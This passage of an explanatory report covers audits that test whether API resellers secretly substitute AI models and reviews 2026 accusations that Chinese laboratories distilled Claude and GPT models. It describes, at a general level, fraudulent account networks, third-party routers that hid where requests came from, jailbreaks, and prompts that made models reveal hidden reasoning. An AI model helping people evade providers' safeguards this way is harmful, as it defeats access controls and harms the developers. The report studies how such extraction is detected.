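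The auditors also chose their services differently. Zhang and colleagues picked three resellers for their popularity and range of models, and excluded services such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests. They don't extend their results to the other 14 resellers. Parikh tried every host that OpenRouter listed for the chosen open models. No audit drew a random sample of the market, so none of these percentages is an estimate of how common substitution is overall.

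### How many flags are correct

The proportion of correct flags depends on how many endpoints are dishonest to begin with. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 5% are dishonest, with a power of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The test flags 45 of the 50 dishonest endpoints. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest ones, or 47.5 on average. The share of flags that are correct is

45 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49%.

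An accusation based on one such flag would be wrong about half the time, even though the test is accurate by the usual standards. If half of all endpoints were dishonest, as might be true in parts of the reseller market, about 95% of the test's flags would be correct.

Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a flag much more likely to be correct. If 5% of endpoints are dishonest, 83% of flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 13% would be at the rate of 5 in 16 that Fang and colleagues observed for LLMmap.

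A second test with the same power and false-alarm rate would raise the figure from 49% to about 94% for endpoints that fail both, provided the two tests make mistakes independently. Rerunning the same test does not meet that condition, because a hidden system prompt that caused the first false alarm will probably cause the second. All four endpoints that Parikh found mismatched failed to match the claimed model in every follow-up run, including the Kimi endpoint, whose mismatch likely has an innocent explanation.

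### From a flag to an accusation

Repeating the test on another day with new questions is still worth doing first, because it removes chance errors and brief faults. The auditor also has to check that every request reaches the same host and that the reference is genuine. The next useful step is to compare the endpoint with legitimate variants of the claimed model, which is how Parikh found the likely explanation for the Kimi mismatch.

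If no legitimate setting fits, the auditor needs a second kind of evidence that points to a particular substitute. Token counts provided it for Maverick because Gemma 4 has a different tokenizer. They could not distinguish Mistral's two releases, and a benchmark score would rarely identify the substitute in such a case either. On GPQA, Zhang and colleagues measured 42.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 44.6% for the official GPT-4o mini, which Qwen may have replaced on service H.

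The provider should then have a chance to answer the evidence, since it can check which model file its servers loaded. An intermediary such as OpenRouter can confirm from its own records that the requests reached the endpoint in question. A denial that leaves the measurements unexplained, like the one Parikh received, is a weak defence. But an accusation of fraud also needs evidence of intent, because loading the wrong model by mistake would produce the same answers and token counts.

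## Case reports: accusations of copying and relabelling

A developer that suspects a rival of distilling its model can study the answers of the rival's model, as any outsider can. It also has its own server logs, which show who opened each account, where the requests came from and what they contained. The main accusations of 2026 are based on such logs.

### Three laboratories and 16 million exchanges

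On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a total of over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the traffic to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
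| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The DeepSeek accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

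A single request would rarely have revealed a campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might send. It looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are strong evidence that people at these laboratories queried Claude on a large scale. Readers can't check the records, because the post contains no logs, addresses or account records. The totals are harder to assess than the attribution, because the post doesn't explain how Anthropic separated distillation requests from those of unrelated customers when it counted. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the two kinds of request.

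Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The denial could be true even if Moonshot made some use of Claude, since developers also query rival models to compare them with their own. But 3.4 million exchanges would be a lot for that purpose.

### From queries to a finished model

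Anthropic also claims that the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. It can't establish this from its logs. Measuring Claude's contribution to a model would require comparing that model with the one the laboratory would have built without Claude's answers, and nobody outside the laboratory can train the second model.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much difference they made. DeepSeek's 150,000 were only about 1% of the total, but Rawat and colleagues improved small models with about 1,000 answers. A large laboratory, however, has many other sources of training data and may discard much of what it collects, so even 13 million answers could have made little difference.

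Detection also depends on how the laboratory used the answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade some answers against a rubric, to provide scores for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns which of its own answers Claude scores highly, but may never be given a sentence that Claude wrote, so a test that looks for the teacher's wording would probably miss the copying. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. This kind of copying should be easier to detect, because the checkpoint test needed DeepSeek R1's reasoning to recognise R1's students.

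Anthropic could have tested the laboratories' released models, for instance with DistillTrace, but it reports no such test in the post. A negative result would have meant little, because DistillTrace misses most distilled models when its false-alarm rate is kept low. A secret watermark would give better evidence, but Anthropic's watermarked models date from August 2026 or later, too late for these campaigns.

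### Claims about Alibaba and DeepSeek

Anthropic made its next, larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. A news report carried by Euronext puts the number of exchanges with Claude at more than 28.8 million, or about 640,000 a day. The operators mainly wanted help with software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

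Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Neither point rules out that Alibaba's staff opened all the accounts.

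OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek on 12 February. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, which quotes OpenAI's disclosure to the House Select Committee on China, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation and got around OpenAI's restrictions through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Logs can show automated collection and disguised access, but OpenAI would have had to infer from the requests, or learn from another source, that the outputs were for distillation.

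### Kimi K3 and the name Claude

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. About a week later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop the model. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes him as saying the government had "information" about this and about an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded".

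Independent researchers also objected that the government had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Some pointed to K3's technical innovations, but these don't rule out distillation, because a laboratory can design a new kind of network and still train it on another model's answers.

K3 is unusual among these cases because outsiders also found evidence in its outputs. The Insider's Russian report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them.

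A count is much better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can fake or produce with a system prompt. The count suggests that K3's training data included text in which an assistant calls itself Claude. But Moonshot could have got that text directly from Claude or from conversations other people had posted online. The name "Claude" also doesn't distinguish Fable from older Claude models, so it can't confirm Kratsios's specific claim.

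The count is hard to interpret without knowing how often comparable models call themselves Claude when they haven't learned from it. Such models may be hard to find. Locally run GLM models have also called themselves Claude, but their developer, Z.AI, is among the companies that the US government later accused of distillation. If a model never called itself Claude, that would be only weak evidence against distillation, because a laboratory can delete the word "Claude" from the data before training.

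Moonshot promised to publish K3's full weights on 27 July, and The Insider suggested that this could clarify the model's origin. The weights would be of limited help, because outsiders couldn't compare them with Claude's. They could compute how well K3 predicts Claude's answers, but the checkpoint test would also require a version of K3 from before the suspected distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This fits what Kratsios said, but it is again a record of queries.

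### OpenAI's claims against Moonshot

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI had traced a core part of a campaign to individuals linked to Moonshot. The operators had found ways to make OpenAI's models output their hidden reasoning. The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, about four each, which was too few for any one account to stand out by volume. OpenAI eventually connected over 15,000 users to the network, and said it had shut the network down by 28 July.

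The peak came a week after K3's release, so those answers can't have shaped the original K3, but they could have gone into a later model. In October, the news outlet The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 had both benefited from training on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* says the report relied on people with direct knowledge of the matter, and none of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

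People inside a laboratory could know what went into a training run, which OpenAI can't determine from its logs. But these sources are anonymous, and International Business Times UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support their claims.

The same article says the laboratories turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. Anthropic estimates that its new safeguards cut the data lost to distillers by 90% to 99%. That estimate can cover only the distillation Anthropic recognises, so the estimated loss would also fall if distillers got better at hiding.

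### Washington and Beijing

The US government had begun making general accusations in April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a memo in which Kratsios described coordinated campaigns that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the resulting models only "appear to match" American ones. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the memo "pure slander".

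On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six companies. MeriTalk reports that the six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also describes which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

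The agencies claim, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. A count of extracted tokens doesn't support this claim without some knowledge of the rest of the companies' training. The agencies may have that knowledge from intelligence.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and accused Washington of a double standard because American companies distil models too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The advisory had already acknowledged that distillation can be legitimate (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). The two governments disagree about large-scale covert collection, and the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address the false accounts.

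### Breach of terms or breach of law

The most straightforward complaint is breach of contract. OpenAI's customer agreement generally forbids using its outputs to develop competing models. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating corporate law, but the breaches Anthropic named in its post were of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Copyright is a weak basis for a legal claim over distillation. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that copyright requires a human author, which an American court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, then under traditional doctrine training on them isn't infringement. Copyright also doesn't protect methods or functional processes, and Karim sees distillation as copying a model's behaviour rather than its text or code.

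The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that distillation is not illegal, but that US officials warned Chinese regulators in July that collecting outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

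The US government could act without winning that argument in court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table". Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so new rules might also be necessary.

### Palmyra X5

The evidence about Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, comes almost entirely from its outputs. Parikh found that its answers fit Qwen3 235B's profile better than the next candidate's by 2.3 nats per question. This means the answers to a typical question are about ten times as probable under Qwen3 235B as under the next candidate.

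For comparison, 92 endpoints in Parikh's OpenRouter audit matched their claimed model, by a median margin of 1.6 nats per question. The two margins aren't strictly comparable, because each depends on which close relatives of the model are on the list. But Bruckner's one-token tasks gave a similar result: the distance between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B equalled the median distance between two halves of a single model's answers.

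Even so, the match doesn't prove derivation, as Parikh cautions. If Palmyra X5 derives from Qwen3 235B, Writer might have fine-tuned that model or trained a different one on its answers. Fine-tuning seems more likely, because the small student models in experiments by Huang and colleagues still resembled their starting models more than their teachers. Writer's service also charges for 243 input tokens when a user sends a one-line question, so hidden instructions may be affecting the match.

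Writer's technical report on Palmyra x6, the successor to X5, names GLM-5.2 as its base model. This shows that the company has built on another laboratory's model and disclosed it, but it doesn't show what the company did for X5.

Token counts could help decide between the two explanations. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, while a student can learn from a teacher that splits text differently. If Palmyra X5's counts differed from Qwen3 235B's by the same amount on many long texts, fine-tuning would become more likely but not certain, because a developer can adopt another model's tokenizer for a model it trains from scratch.

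### What settled each case

The table adds two cases from earlier sections, in which the method of proof was different.

| Case | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ox Alpha, the anonymous model on OpenRouter | Developer's announcement | Z.AI confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Gemma 4 sold as Llama 4 Maverick | Token counts and fingerprint | Strong case, though the provider disagreed |
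| Claude and GPT campaigns | Developers' unpublished logs | Querying probable, effect on the models unknown |
| Kimi K3 and Claude Fable | Unpublished government information, self-reported name | Disputed |
| GPT-6 Astra and two later models | Anonymous sources | Unverified |
| Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B | Resemblance | Unexplained |

None of these cases was decided by comparing weights. A comparison would probably settle the Palmyra X5 case, because lightly fine-tuned weights stay close to the originals. It can't settle the distillation cases, where the student model may share no weights with its teacher.

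A developer's logs can connect an account to a laboratory, but they don't record what happens to the answers after they are sent. If a released model resembles the teacher, that can connect the two models, but it doesn't identify who collected the teacher's text. A developer with both kinds of evidence would have a much stronger case, especially if the suspect model resembled the teacher most on the tasks the accounts had targeted. None of the accusers has published such a comparison.

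Only training records or an admission would show directly that a laboratory trained a particular model on another model's answers. Admissions of distillation in general are not rare. For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found researchers openly describing how they used American models to create training data for smaller Chinese ones. Proving a case against one laboratory would require a similar document about the specific model.
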